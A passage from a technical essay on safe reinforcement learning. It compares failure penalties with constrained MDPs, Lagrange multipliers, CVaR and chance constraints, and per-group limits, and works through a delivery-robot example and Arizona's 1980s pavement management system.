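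The 2023 definition of controllability also fails when two policies have identical risk, because C is then zero and the formula gives no answer. This happens if the operator adds a second slow route that is just as safe as the first. But the new route doesn't make the fast one more attractive, so a penalty of about 5,000 would still be enough.

### Estimating the penalty during training

C and D are hard to measure because they depend on every possible policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead base the penalty on value estimates, the predictions of return from each state that many reinforcement-learning algorithms already maintain. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated and the lowest and highest rewards it has received. When it enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest value minus the highest value instead of the usual reward, or the lowest reward if that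 is lower.

The difference between the two values replaces (R_min − R_max) × D, the most that a policy could gain or lose through ordinary rewards. The shortcut omits C, in effect setting it to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify this for deterministic environments in which the agent can reach a safe goal. In other environments, they expect the penalty to grow during training, because each accident lowers the value estimates and widens the gap between the lowest and highest estimates.

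They tested this in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and where a random action sometimes overrides its choice. The agent learned larger penalties when random actions were more frequent. In their Safety Gym tests, the shortcut also led to fewer failures than two constrained algorithms.

The method would not work on the delivery robot, however. If the robot's estimates start at zero and rise towards 10.5, the reward for a good trip, the penalty settles at about 10.5, nearly 500 times too small. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the grid-world experiment, a collision lowers the estimate for the fast route by about 2, and later uneventful trips restore it long before another collision is likely. Collisions are too rare for the penalty to grow the way Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect. The lava was a frequent danger, so the grid-world result doesn't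 show that the method can handle a rare one.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of this work, keeps the same rule. The rule is attractive mainly because it is convenient. It changes only the agent's rewards, so it works with any base algorithm, and it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

### The safest policy at any price

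These theorems show how to get the safest policy available, which may not be the one the operator wants. Within the delivery operator's limit, the robot could take the fast route on one trip in five and earn an average of 10.1 per trip. With a penalty well above 5,000, it always takes the slow route and earns an average of 10.

That loss is small, but it can be much larger when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose the slow route had 10 collisions in 10 million trips, and a third route had 9 but a reward of only 2 per trip. Under ROSARL's definition, the third route is the only safe choice. With a penalty above 80 million, the robot would take it, giving up 80 million in reward over 10 million trips to prevent one collision. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces very risk-averse policies.

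Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, show how awkward the choice of penalty becomes when an operator wants something in between. They study planning problems in which an agent can get permanently stuck. In their example, one route always reaches the goal and uses 20 units of, say, fuel. The other reaches it only 40% of the time, using 25 units, and otherwise fails after 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky route's average is

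0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

The planner therefore chooses the risky route, even though it fails more often and uses more fuel when it succeeds, because failures come early and save fuel. Raising the penalty above about 11.7 fixes the problem in this example. But Roche and colleagues also found that if the penalty is too large, the planner maximises safety whatever success rate the operator asked for.

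Massiani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their guarantee covers only tasks in which the agent can and must avoid failure completely, and they call penalties "ill-suited" to tasks that allow some risk. If random disturbances leave no state completely safe, they expect penalties to worsen the agent's performance on the task.

The theorems also require someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe. That is easy for a collision, but much harder for poor service to a slow-moving customer. ROSARL requires an unsafe state to end the episode, so its theorem doesn't cover a robot that blocks a mobility scooter and then carries on with its delivery, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues think it could be extended. They also treat all unsafe endings as equally bad, so a scraped bumper and an injured pedestrian would get the same penalty. They suggest weighting the penalty by severity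 in future work, but that would reintroduce the judgement that the automatic method was meant to avoid.

### The practical cost of very large penalties

Massiani and colleagues' result that a penalty can't be too large applies to exact optimal policies. An agent that is still learning does incur the penalty, sometimes often, which causes several problems.

One drawback of a large penalty is slower learning. In the lava grid world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. The smallest produced unsafe policies, while with the largest the agent took longer to settle on any policy. The ordinary rewards were 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, so the largest penalty was only five times the reward for success. The delivery robot needs a penalty nearly 500 times the reward for a trip.

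Large penalties can also discourage exploration, as Massiani and colleagues note. An agent that receives a huge penalty early in training may avoid anything similar, including actions that would have helped it learn to get through safely. Designers of driving rewards have the same reason to keep crash penalties low.

Massiani and colleagues add that the training problem may become ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in one quantity overwhelm the others. Suppose two routes both have a collision chance of 1 in 10,000 and their rewards, apart from the penalty, differ by 0.1. With a penalty of 5,000, returns have a standard deviation of about 50, so to learn which route is better, the robot would need around 250,000 trips on each to estimate the average returns to within 0.1. If a cautious operator raised the penalty to 50,000, the robot would need around 25 million trips on each, because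 the number of trips grows with the square of the penalty.

For these reasons, Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theorem permits any larger one. This penalty is hard to find because the information needed to calculate the threshold is often unavailable. They mention methods from classical optimisation that adjust the penalty step by step instead of fixing it in advance.

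Neural networks weaken the guarantee. In the theory, the penalty lowers the value only of states from which failure is unavoidable. A neural network estimates the values of all states with the same parameters, so a large penalty for one state can alter its estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values.

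## The case for a separate constraint

With a constraint, the designer no longer has to search for a large enough penalty. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that most practical problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. One of its examples is a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

### The formal definition

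Formally, a constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP, with reward function r, plus one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ with limits d₁, …, dₘ. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π and Jᵢ(π) is its expected discounted total of cost i, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

The same form covers things the agent must do often enough. For example, requiring a robot to recharge on at least 2% of its steps is the same as limiting steps without recharging to at most 98%.

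Reinforcement learning inherited the constrained Markov decision process from operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should plan and schedule their work. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar M, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) summarises that history. One of the earliest results was a method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Later work covered tasks that never end, and proved that there is an optimal policy whose action probabilities in each state stay the same at every step. Arizona began scheduling road repairs with such a model almost twenty years before the standard reference, Altman's 1999 book, appeared.

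### Occupancy measures and linear programs

It is awkward to search for the best policy by adjusting action probabilities directly, because a change in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others. The calculation becomes much simpler if the unknowns are shares of time instead. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

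x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

The expected reward at any one step is the probability of each state-action pair multiplied by its reward, added up over all pairs. Discounting these sums, adding them over all steps and grouping the terms by pair gives

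(1 − γ) J(π) = sum over all pairs of x(s, a) × r(s, a)

The rewards are fixed numbers, so the expected return is linear in the shares. If a pair's share doubles, its contribution doubles. The same is true of any cost, with c in place of r.

A designer who writes the constraint in terms of shares also has to multiply the limit d by 1 − γ. Kushwaha and colleagues omit this factor from the limit. With γ = 0.99, a designer who copied their version would allow 100 times the intended cost.

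Some combinations of shares are impossible. A robot can't spend time at a customer's door without first travelling there. The shares therefore have to satisfy one balance equation for each state:

share of time in s = (1 − γ) × (chance of starting in s) + γ × (share of time on pairs that lead to s, each weighted by its chance of doing so)

These equations are also linear. Any non-negative shares that satisfy them belong to some policy, which the designer can recover by dividing each pair's share by the total share for its state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this and shows that any policy that uses the agent's whole history has the same shares as some policy that uses only the current state. The designer therefore needs to consider only policies that use the current state.

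The problem is now a linear program: maximise a linear quantity subject to linear equations and limits. Standard software solves linear programs of moderate size exactly. For the delivery robot, each trip is a single decision, so the shares are simply the fractions of trips by each route:

maximise 10.5 × fast + 10 × slow

subject to fast + slow = 1 and 0.0001 × fast ≤ 0.00002

The second condition limits the fast route to 20% of trips. Average pay rises with the share of fast trips, so the best feasible policy takes the fast route on exactly 20% of trips, which gives an average pay of 10.1.

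Maintenance needs the balance equations too. Imagine a robot that earns 10 per step whether it is in good order or worn. A robot in good order has a 5% chance of becoming worn at each step. A worn robot can keep working, or it can stop for a service, which earns nothing and restores it. If pay is the only objective, the robot never stops for a service. Now suppose that the operator allows it to be worn on at most 10% of steps, and ignore discounting. In the long run, the robot must be repaired as often as it wears out, so

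share of steps spent on services = 0.05 × share of steps in good order

The robot must be in good order on at least 90% of steps, which requires servicing it on at least 4.5% of steps. In the linear program's solution, it is serviced on exactly 4.5%. It works while worn on another 5.5%, so it is worn on 10% of steps in total, and when worn it goes for a service with probability 0.045/0.1, or 45%. The average reward per step falls from 10 to 9.55. Servicing still brings no reward, but the robot does it because no policy without servicing meets the constraint.

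### Arizona's roads

The Arizona Department of Transportation solved a much larger version of this maintenance problem. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model that chose repairs for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile highway network. The model minimized spending subject to a constraint on road condition. In CMDP terms, the reward was the negative of spending, and the constrained "cost" was the amount of road in bad condition.

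The US Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) describes how surveyors measured roughness and cracking on every one-mile segment each year. The department assigned each segment to one of 120 condition states, defined by roughness, cracking, recent change in cracking and the expected time before a repaired surface would crack again. Asphalt roads had 17 possible actions, from routine maintenance to recycling the surface at $6.30 per square yard. Engineers ruled out unsuitable repairs for each state.

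The department used past records to estimate transition probabilities, the chances that a road segment would move from one state to another within a year of a given repair. Over a large network, these probabilities can be read as the share of road that ends up in each state. In the Federal Highway Administration's simplified illustration, 1,000 miles of road start in the same state and receive the same repair. A year later, 800 miles are in one state, 195 in another and 5 in a third.

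The department divided the network into nine categories, by three levels of traffic and three types of climate, and solved each separately. With 120 states and 17 actions, a category had at most 2,040 state-action pairs. The limits depended on traffic:

| Vehicles per day | Acceptably smooth, at least | Unacceptably rough, at most | Acceptably few cracks, at least | Unacceptably cracked, at most |
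|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 60% | 15% | 70% | 20% |
| Over 10,000 | 80% | 5% | 80% | 10% |

Cracking was acceptable if it covered less than 10% of a road's surface and unacceptable at around 30%. The department set the thresholds for roughness using a panel's ratings of the ride on sample roads.

Quiet roads had their own limits, though looser than those for busy roads. Under a single statewide average weighted by traffic, busy roads in good condition could have made up for quiet roads in very poor condition. Separate limits prevented this. Similarly, a limit on the failure rate per encounter with a scooter user prevents good results with other, more numerous pedestrians from making up for failures with scooter users.

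The system then searched for the cheapest set of repairs that met every limit in each of five years. *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the system, confirms that it used linear programming. Medury and Madanat's *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems* describes it as one of the first uses of Markov decision processes in infrastructure management. The paper adds that the system's policies were randomised, which is easy to carry out on a road network because a 45% chance of repair can mean repairing 45% of the miles in the same condition.

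According to *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, the system saved Arizona $14 million in its first year, 1980–81, almost a third of the state's road preservation budget. Forecast savings for the next four years were a further $101 million.

These figures come from people with a stake in the system. Kulkarni worked for Woodward-Clyde, the consultants who shared a management-science award with the department for the work, and Way worked for the department. Besides using constraints, the system introduced statistical predictions of wear and allocated money across the state by a common method instead of by the opinions of district staff. The savings therefore show that a large constrained model was practical and useful, but not that a constraint did better than a penalty would have. Bad road was also not a rare event, since the limits on its share ranged from 5% to 25%.

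Arizona eventually replaced the system. In *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006) explain that the old tools had met the department's original needs, but that it now wanted software to support maintenance operations too. They worked for Stantec, which supplied the replacement. The new software also let the department set performance constraints by type of route.

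### The Lagrangian and the price of a collision

Arizona could use a linear program because it had a short list of states and years of records from which to estimate the transition probabilities. A delivery robot that navigates by camera has no such list or records. Reinforcement-learning researchers therefore usually turn the constraint into a penalty on the reward and let the agent learn by trial and error.

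The Lagrangian combines the return and the constraint in one expression. With a single cost, it is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. A policy loses λ for every unit of cost above the limit and gains λ for every unit below it. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the best policy at a given λ is also the best policy for an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore optimize the policy for a given λ.

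If the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability q, the Lagrangian is

L = 10 + 0.5q − λ × (0.0001q − 0.00002)

Collecting the terms that contain q gives

L = 10 + 0.00002λ + (0.5 − 0.0001λ) × q

The final bracket is positive when λ is below 5,000, so the robot's best policy is always to take the fast route, and negative when λ is above 5,000, so its best policy is always to take the slow one. At exactly 5,000 the two routes tie, so λ alone does not single out the 20% policy.

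The right λ is the one that minimizes the robot's best achievable L. That value is 10.5 − 0.00008λ below λ = 5,000 and 10 + 0.00002λ above it, so it is lowest at λ = 5,000, where it equals 10.1. This matches the optimal average reward in the linear program. The agreement is called strong duality, and it holds for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions, as long as a feasible policy exists, because the problem can be written as a linear program.

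The price is also the extra pay the operator would get by accepting one more collision. If the operator raised the limit from 2 to 3 collisions per 100,000 trips, the robot could take the fast route on 30% of trips instead of 20%. Total pay over those trips would rise by 5,000, from 1,010,000 to 1,015,000.

This is the same number as the break-even penalty, but an operator who uses a penalty has to know the chance of a collision beforehand and revise the penalty whenever that chance changes. Under a constraint, the price follows from the limit. The following table keeps the limit at 2 per 100,000 and makes the fast route progressively safer:

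| Chance of a collision on the fast route | Right price | Fast trips allowed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 10.1 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 | 40% | 10.2 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 20,000 | 80% | 10.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 100% | 10.5 |

In the first three rows, the price rises exactly as fast as the probability of a collision falls, so the expected charge for a fast trip (the price multiplied by that probability) stays at 0.5, the same as the extra pay. This is how a constraint keeps a rare objective from becoming negligible in the expected return. By contrast, a fixed penalty of 6,000 keeps the robot on the slow route when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 40,000, the expected charge is only 0.15, so the robot always takes the fast route and has 2.5 collisions per 100,000 trips, which exceeds the operator's limit even though the route has become safer.

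The price drops to zero in the last row because the robot can take the fast route on every trip and still stay within the limit. A constraint protects a rare objective only if the limit is strict enough to rule out what the robot would otherwise do. An operator who worries about a 1-in-1-million event needs a limit on that scale. With a limit of 1 in 5 million, the price would be 500,000.

In practice, the training algorithm doesn't know the right price. It starts with a guess, often zero, and corrects it repeatedly with a one-line rule:

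λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. If the cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises, and the next round of training gives more weight to avoiding the cost. If the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

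When collisions are rare, the penalty per collision adjusts slowly unless the step size is large. A robot that always takes the fast route exceeds its limit by only 0.00008 collisions per trip. Even with perfect measurements, raising the penalty from 0 to 5,000 would take 62.5 million updates with a step size of 1, but 1,000 updates with a step size of 62,500. Too large a step size can make the penalty oscillate around the right value.

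Still, a step size may be easier to choose than a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalties and as step sizes. None of the penalties brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the step sizes did. The other five, which were the smallest, failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

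### Requirements that people can check

The *Position* paper is about deep learning in general, and its case for constraints concerns how people understand requirements as much as how algorithms work. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself, because it only weights one quantity against others that may have different units. If the delivery operator starts recording pay in cents instead of dollars, the penalty has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect, but the limit remains 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, which an insurer or a city council can understand without seeing the reward function.

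For the same reason, they expect limits to carry over more naturally from one task to another. Suppose that in a second city the fast route earns 2 more than the slow one and has a collision chance of 1 in 20,000. The right penalty there is 40,000. An operator who reused a penalty of 6,000 would get the fast route on every trip and 5 collisions per 100,000 trips, while reusing the limit would give the fast route on 40% of trips and the intended 2 collisions. The operator might choose a different limit for the second city, perhaps because the route passes a school, but that would be a decision about safety rather than a correction for different earnings.

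Finding a suitable coefficient can also take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a penalty coefficient that would make a neural network set half of its parameters to zero. The search took seven complete training runs, two to find values on either side of the target and five to close in on it. A constrained method can reach the same target in one run. In their two timing tests, constrained runs took longer than penalised ones, by about 2% in one test and 5% in the other.

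The accountability argument matters most for rare events, because a harmful change may take months to show up in the accident figures. A stated limit is a true-or-false claim about the system, so others can check it and object to it. Anyone who relaxes the limit has to change the stated requirement, whereas a team can lower a penalty coefficient and describe the change as routine tuning.

For the delivery robot, such a change might hide an increase in collisions. With a penalty of 6,000, the robot always takes the slow route and has no collisions. If an engineer lowers the penalty to 4,000 because training is slow, the robot switches to the fast route and has 10 collisions per 100,000 trips, but the edited line contains no collision rate. To get the same result under a constraint, the engineer would have to change the limit from "2 per 100,000" to "10 per 100,000".

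This argument is strong, but it applies to written targets as much as to constrained training. An operator could train with a penalty, publish a maximum collision rate and test the robot against it. Outsiders can also examine a penalty, as Knox and colleagues did when they worked out what collision rates would be acceptable under published driving rewards. But they had to derive those rates themselves, whereas a constrained formulation has to include the limit.

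Stating a limit also doesn't guarantee that the robot meets it. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, although the same is true of a model trained with a penalty. Checking whether the robot meets the limit takes a long time when the event is rare. An auditor would need about 150,000 trips without a collision to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 2 in 100,000.

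### When a limit is the wrong tool, and who chooses it

Ramirez and colleagues argue for a separate constraint only when a requirement is non-negotiable. They concede that a penalty may work better for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. In such cases, like the collision that only scrapes a bumper, a strict limit would separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem justifies.

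Even for serious harms, a limit, unlike a penalty, gives the agent no reason to do better than the limit. The delivery robot uses its full allowance of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, and would even if the fast route earned only one cent more than the slow one. An operator can correct this by combining the limit with a penalty. If each collision does 1,000 of damage, the operator can subtract 1,000 from the reward for each collision and keep the limit. The fast route's average advantage then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the right multiplier falls from 5,000 to 4,000. If the fast route's extra pay dropped below 0.1 per trip, the penalty alone would keep the robot on the slow route.

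Someone has to choose the limit as well as write the cost function, and a limit set too low can make the problem impossible to solve. If the slow route had 3 collisions per 100,000 trips, no policy could meet a limit of 2, and the multiplier would keep rising throughout training. Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a useful warning, because a multiplier that keeps growing often means that the agent cannot satisfy the constraint.

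Arizona based its limits on the condition of its roads in 1980, not on a theory of how good a road should be. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the department found that its network was generally in good condition that year and made the existing mix of good and bad roads the standard. A state with neglected roads could have used the same method to set a low standard. Arizona's managers then ran the model to see whether the budget would cover the repairs, which it did. If it hadn't, they would have set new standards and run the model again.

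So managers still traded money against road quality, but they did it when they set the limits. They could run the model with different standards, see what each would cost, and take the figures to the state legislature.

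## The case against averaging the cost as well

A constrained MDP keeps a rare harm out of the average reward, but it still averages the cost. Supporters of risk measures such as CVaR object that averaging costs can make a rare disaster look minor, just as averaging rewards can.

So far the delivery robot's cost has been 1 for any collision. Suppose the operator sets the cost to the size of the loss instead. On one route the robot scrapes a gatepost on 1 trip in 100, at a cost of 1. On another it injures someone on 1 trip in 100,000, at a cost of 1,000. Both routes have an expected cost of 0.01, so a limit on expected cost either allows both or forbids both.

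CVaR, the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, distinguishes the routes only if that fraction is small enough:

| | Scrape route | Injury route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of trips | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 0.001% | 1 | 1,000 |

In 100,000 trips on the injury route, the worst 1% are 1,000 trips, one with a loss of 1,000 and 999 with no loss, so their average loss is 1. The worst 0.1% are 100 trips that include the same loss, so their average loss is 10. As long as the harm is rarer than the chosen fraction, CVaR here equals the expected cost divided by that fraction. A CVaR limit of 0.5 over the worst 1% is then equivalent to an expected-cost limit of 0.005. A risk measure therefore hides events much rarer than its level, and an operator who cares about a 1-in-100,000 injury has to choose a fraction of about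 that size.

### Costs that build up during a run

The operator could also fix this example without CVaR. If an injury is worse than 1,000 scrapes, its cost should be more than 1,000 times the cost of a scrape. A constrained MDP also allows several costs, so the operator could limit injuries separately from scrapes. When a cost is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of the harm, so averaging hides no difference in severity.

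These fixes work less well when a large loss builds up from many small ones, because there is no single event to name. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100.

They looked for this pattern in simulated navigation tasks, where a robot incurs cost as it passes through hazards. Five standard algorithms were trained with an expected-cost limit of 25 per episode. In their worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. However, eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the limit on average. Two other cases are better evidence that a policy with an acceptable average cost can still have very costly episodes. The ninth combination,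 which used an algorithm called CPO, had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. In a separate comparison on a box-pushing task, another algorithm had a mean of 8 and a worst-tenth average of 76.

The same problem arises in language-model training. Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful while limiting the expected harm of its responses, as scored by a learned cost model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before this training. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the old one to exceed any given level of harm. Few pairs of models can be ranked this way, so the training method adds up the improvements across the distribution and requires a large enough total.

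Chittepu and colleagues' models gave less harmful responses than Safe RLHF's and remained competitive on helpfulness. But the total includes only improvements, so a model could meet the requirement while its rarest responses got worse. They acknowledge that the total does not prove the ideal condition holds. They also let the designer give more weight to the worst responses, because otherwise improving 1 response in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the total.

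### Limits on large losses and on single runs

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some level:

probability(total cost > ℓ) ≤ ε

If the operator sets ℓ at 100 and ε at 1 in a million, the scrape route passes and the injury route fails. The chance constraint does not depend on how far a loss exceeds ℓ, so a loss of 101 counts the same as a loss of a million. A CVaR constraint takes the size of the loss into account and is stricter. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) explains that a policy whose CVaR over the worst fraction ε is at most ℓ always satisfies the chance constraint with the same ε and ℓ.

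A chance constraint fits into an ordinary constrained MDP if each run has a cost of 1 when its total exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. But the effect of the next small loss depends on the losses before it. A robot with 99 units of damage has to be more careful than an undamaged one at the same street corner. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the cost so far to the state.

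In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a ten-step task to measure how much return a policy gains by taking past costs into account. The best possible return was 25 without a constraint and 15.00 with a limit of 15 on the expected cost. When they applied the same limit to the worst half of runs, the best return was 12.07 for a policy that ignored past costs and 14.40 for one that took them into account. For the worst tenth, the figures were 9.40 and 13.93. Ignoring past costs therefore accounted for much of the return lost under these stricter limits.

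A stricter rule forbids any run from exceeding the limit. Jiang and colleagues suggest this for an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. The learner again has to track the cost so far, and it must leave enough in reserve for whatever might happen next.

A limit can also apply at every state, so that the agent never enters a state from which it cannot avoid a violation. The learner must then predict, for each state, the worst violation ahead. In one version that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the agent pursues reward where the prediction is acceptable and otherwise tries only to reduce the predicted violation.

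Strict limits suit dangers that the agent can avoid completely. They would forbid the delivery robot's fast route, because any trip on it might end in a collision. If the slow route had even a 1-in-a-million chance of a collision, no policy would be feasible.

### Separate limits for rare users

Averages can also hide failures that all fall on the same people. If the operator allows the robot to fail 1% of users, the robot can meet this limit by failing every member of a group that makes up 1% of users and nobody else. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the general bound. A limit of δ on the overall average guarantees only that the average within a group with share w is at most δ/w. If the robot meets scooter users on 1 trip in 1,000, the overall limit would have to be 0.005% to guarantee that it fails no more than 5% of them.

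A CVaR limit over the worst 1% of cases protects every group that makes up at least 1% of users, including groups nobody has thought to identify, because no such group can do worse on average than the worst 1%. But the limit is very demanding when each trip either succeeds or fails. Capping the failure rate among the worst 1% at 5% means the robot can fail only 0.05% of all users. Separate limits of 5% for each group would allow up to 100 times as many failures.

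*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train with separate limits. The method labels each state with the groups it belongs to and requires each group's expected total reward to reach a threshold. A group that the robot seldom meets will have a low total even if the robot serves it perfectly, so the operator has to adjust each group's threshold for how often the robot meets it.

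Overlapping groups complicate this. A robot might serve both older people and scooter users well on average, but not older scooter users. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations. Eaton and colleagues' algorithms avoid listing them all by searching for groups whose results fall short and giving those groups more weight in the next round of training.

When costs are averaged, the result may be a random mixture of policies that meets the thresholds even though each policy in it badly fails some group. To prevent this, Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only shortfalls, so that one policy's surplus cannot cancel another's shortfall.

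### Helping the worst-off group

Another option is to maximise the return of whichever group has the lowest, so that the operator doesn't have to choose thresholds. Suppose a delivery gives slow-moving users a return of 5 and everyone else a return of 20. Waiting longer at the door adds 10 for slow-moving users and takes 0.2 from the others, so the lowest return rises from 5 to 15. The robot would therefore wait, even if slow-moving users are only 1% of the total and waiting lowers the average return.

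This objective can also justify large losses for tiny gains. From the new position of 15 and 19.8, it would favour a change that gave slow-moving users another 0.01 and took 4 from everyone else. It also compares benefits between groups, so doubling the units for one group can change which group is worst off.

Separate thresholds avoid the first problem if the operator can state what each group needs. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies how to choose whose preferences to collect, finds that maximising average utility can leave some groups' requirements unmet even when the budget is enough to meet them all.

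Worst-group training also needs an accurate measure of what the rare group wants. One such method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators and then trains the language model for the group with the lowest reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) compared MaxMin-RLHF with their own method, in which the groups' reward models share a layer trained on all groups' data. They varied the size of the minority group and trained a small language model, GPT-2, to continue film reviews. The simulated majority wanted concise text, while the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also concise.

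| Minority share of the data | Minority score, separate reward models | Minority score, shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

Training with the true preferences instead of learned ones gave a minority score of 0.808. Although MaxMin-RLHF aims to help the worst-off group, its minority score fell as the minority became rarer, because the minority's reward model had less training data.

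The shared layer helped in this test partly because both groups valued conciseness. On school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed reasoning, the shared layer gave a higher minority score at shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, but a lower one at 15% and 20%. Both methods also used each annotator's group label, which a developer often would not have. Since both were designed to help the worst-off group, the experiment does not measure how much either improves on ordinary averaging.

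### Learners that bid for control

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, train a separate learner on each objective's reward instead of combining the objectives into one reward. At regular intervals, every learner proposes an action and submits a bid, and the highest bidder controls the robot for the next few steps. Bidding reduces reward, since otherwise every learner would bid the maximum. Under the Winner-Pays rule, only the winner loses reward, and under All-Pay, every learner loses the amount it bid.

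A learner's control gain is the difference between the reward it expects if it wins the next interval and the reward it expects if it loses. Shabadi and Mallik prove that under Winner-Pays, the learner with the largest control gain wins whenever each learner has settled on a definite bid that it would not gain by changing. The theorem requires the largest gain to exceed every other by more than the price of one unit of bidding, and the maximum bid to be high enough. The proof is by contradiction. If a rival won, it could not be paying more than its own gain, so the learner with the largest gain could outbid it by one unit and still come out ahead.

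All-Pay gives a weaker guarantee. With three or more learners, the best strategies involve random bids, and the learner with the largest gain wins with probability

1 − (second-largest gain) / (2 × largest gain)

A learner whose gain is twice that of its nearest rival therefore wins only 75% of the time.

Shabadi and Mallik tested both rules in a simulated shelter, where a robot brings food to up to eight wandering cats before they leave. The score was the number of cats fed minus the number missed. All-Pay averaged 72.5 and Winner-Pays 49.4, while single learners trained on the combined reward averaged between −52 and −14. But all the cats were equally important, so the experiment did not test a rare objective against a common one.

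The size of each learner's reward still affects which learner wins the auction. Suppose one learner receives the delivery robot's pay and another loses K for each collision. The pay learner gains 0.5 by choosing the fast route, and the collision learner gains K/10,000 by choosing the slow one. With K = 100, the collision learner gains only 0.01, so it loses the auction. It has the larger gain only when K is above 5,000, the same break-even penalty as before. Under All-Pay, the pay learner would still win a quarter of the trips at K = 10,000 if a third learner had a smaller stake. That would cause 2.5 collisions per 100,000 trips, more than the operator's limit.

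Bidding is more promising for a rare need that the learner can predict. When the battery is nearly flat, losing control would almost certainly strand the robot, so a recharging learner's gain rises sharply. Shabadi and Mallik prove a similar result for fixed goals with deadlines: a goal that is about to expire has a larger gain than goals with time to spare. Even for these goals, the penalty for missing a deadline has to be larger than any reward for meeting one. They acknowledge that one urgent goal can win control when serving several less urgent ones would do more good.

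### Data, difficulty and caution

Measures that focus on the worst cases are estimated from less data. A CVaR estimate over the worst 0.1% uses the losses from only 100 of every 100,000 trips. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the resulting training signal can become noisier in inverse proportion to the chosen fraction. An expected-cost limit is little better if the harm is that rare, since most trips then contain no information about it. This objection to CVaR is strongest when most trips have some cost, because CVaR then leaves out most of the data on cost.

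Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost across all runs. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, as long as μ is below ℓ:

probability(total cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

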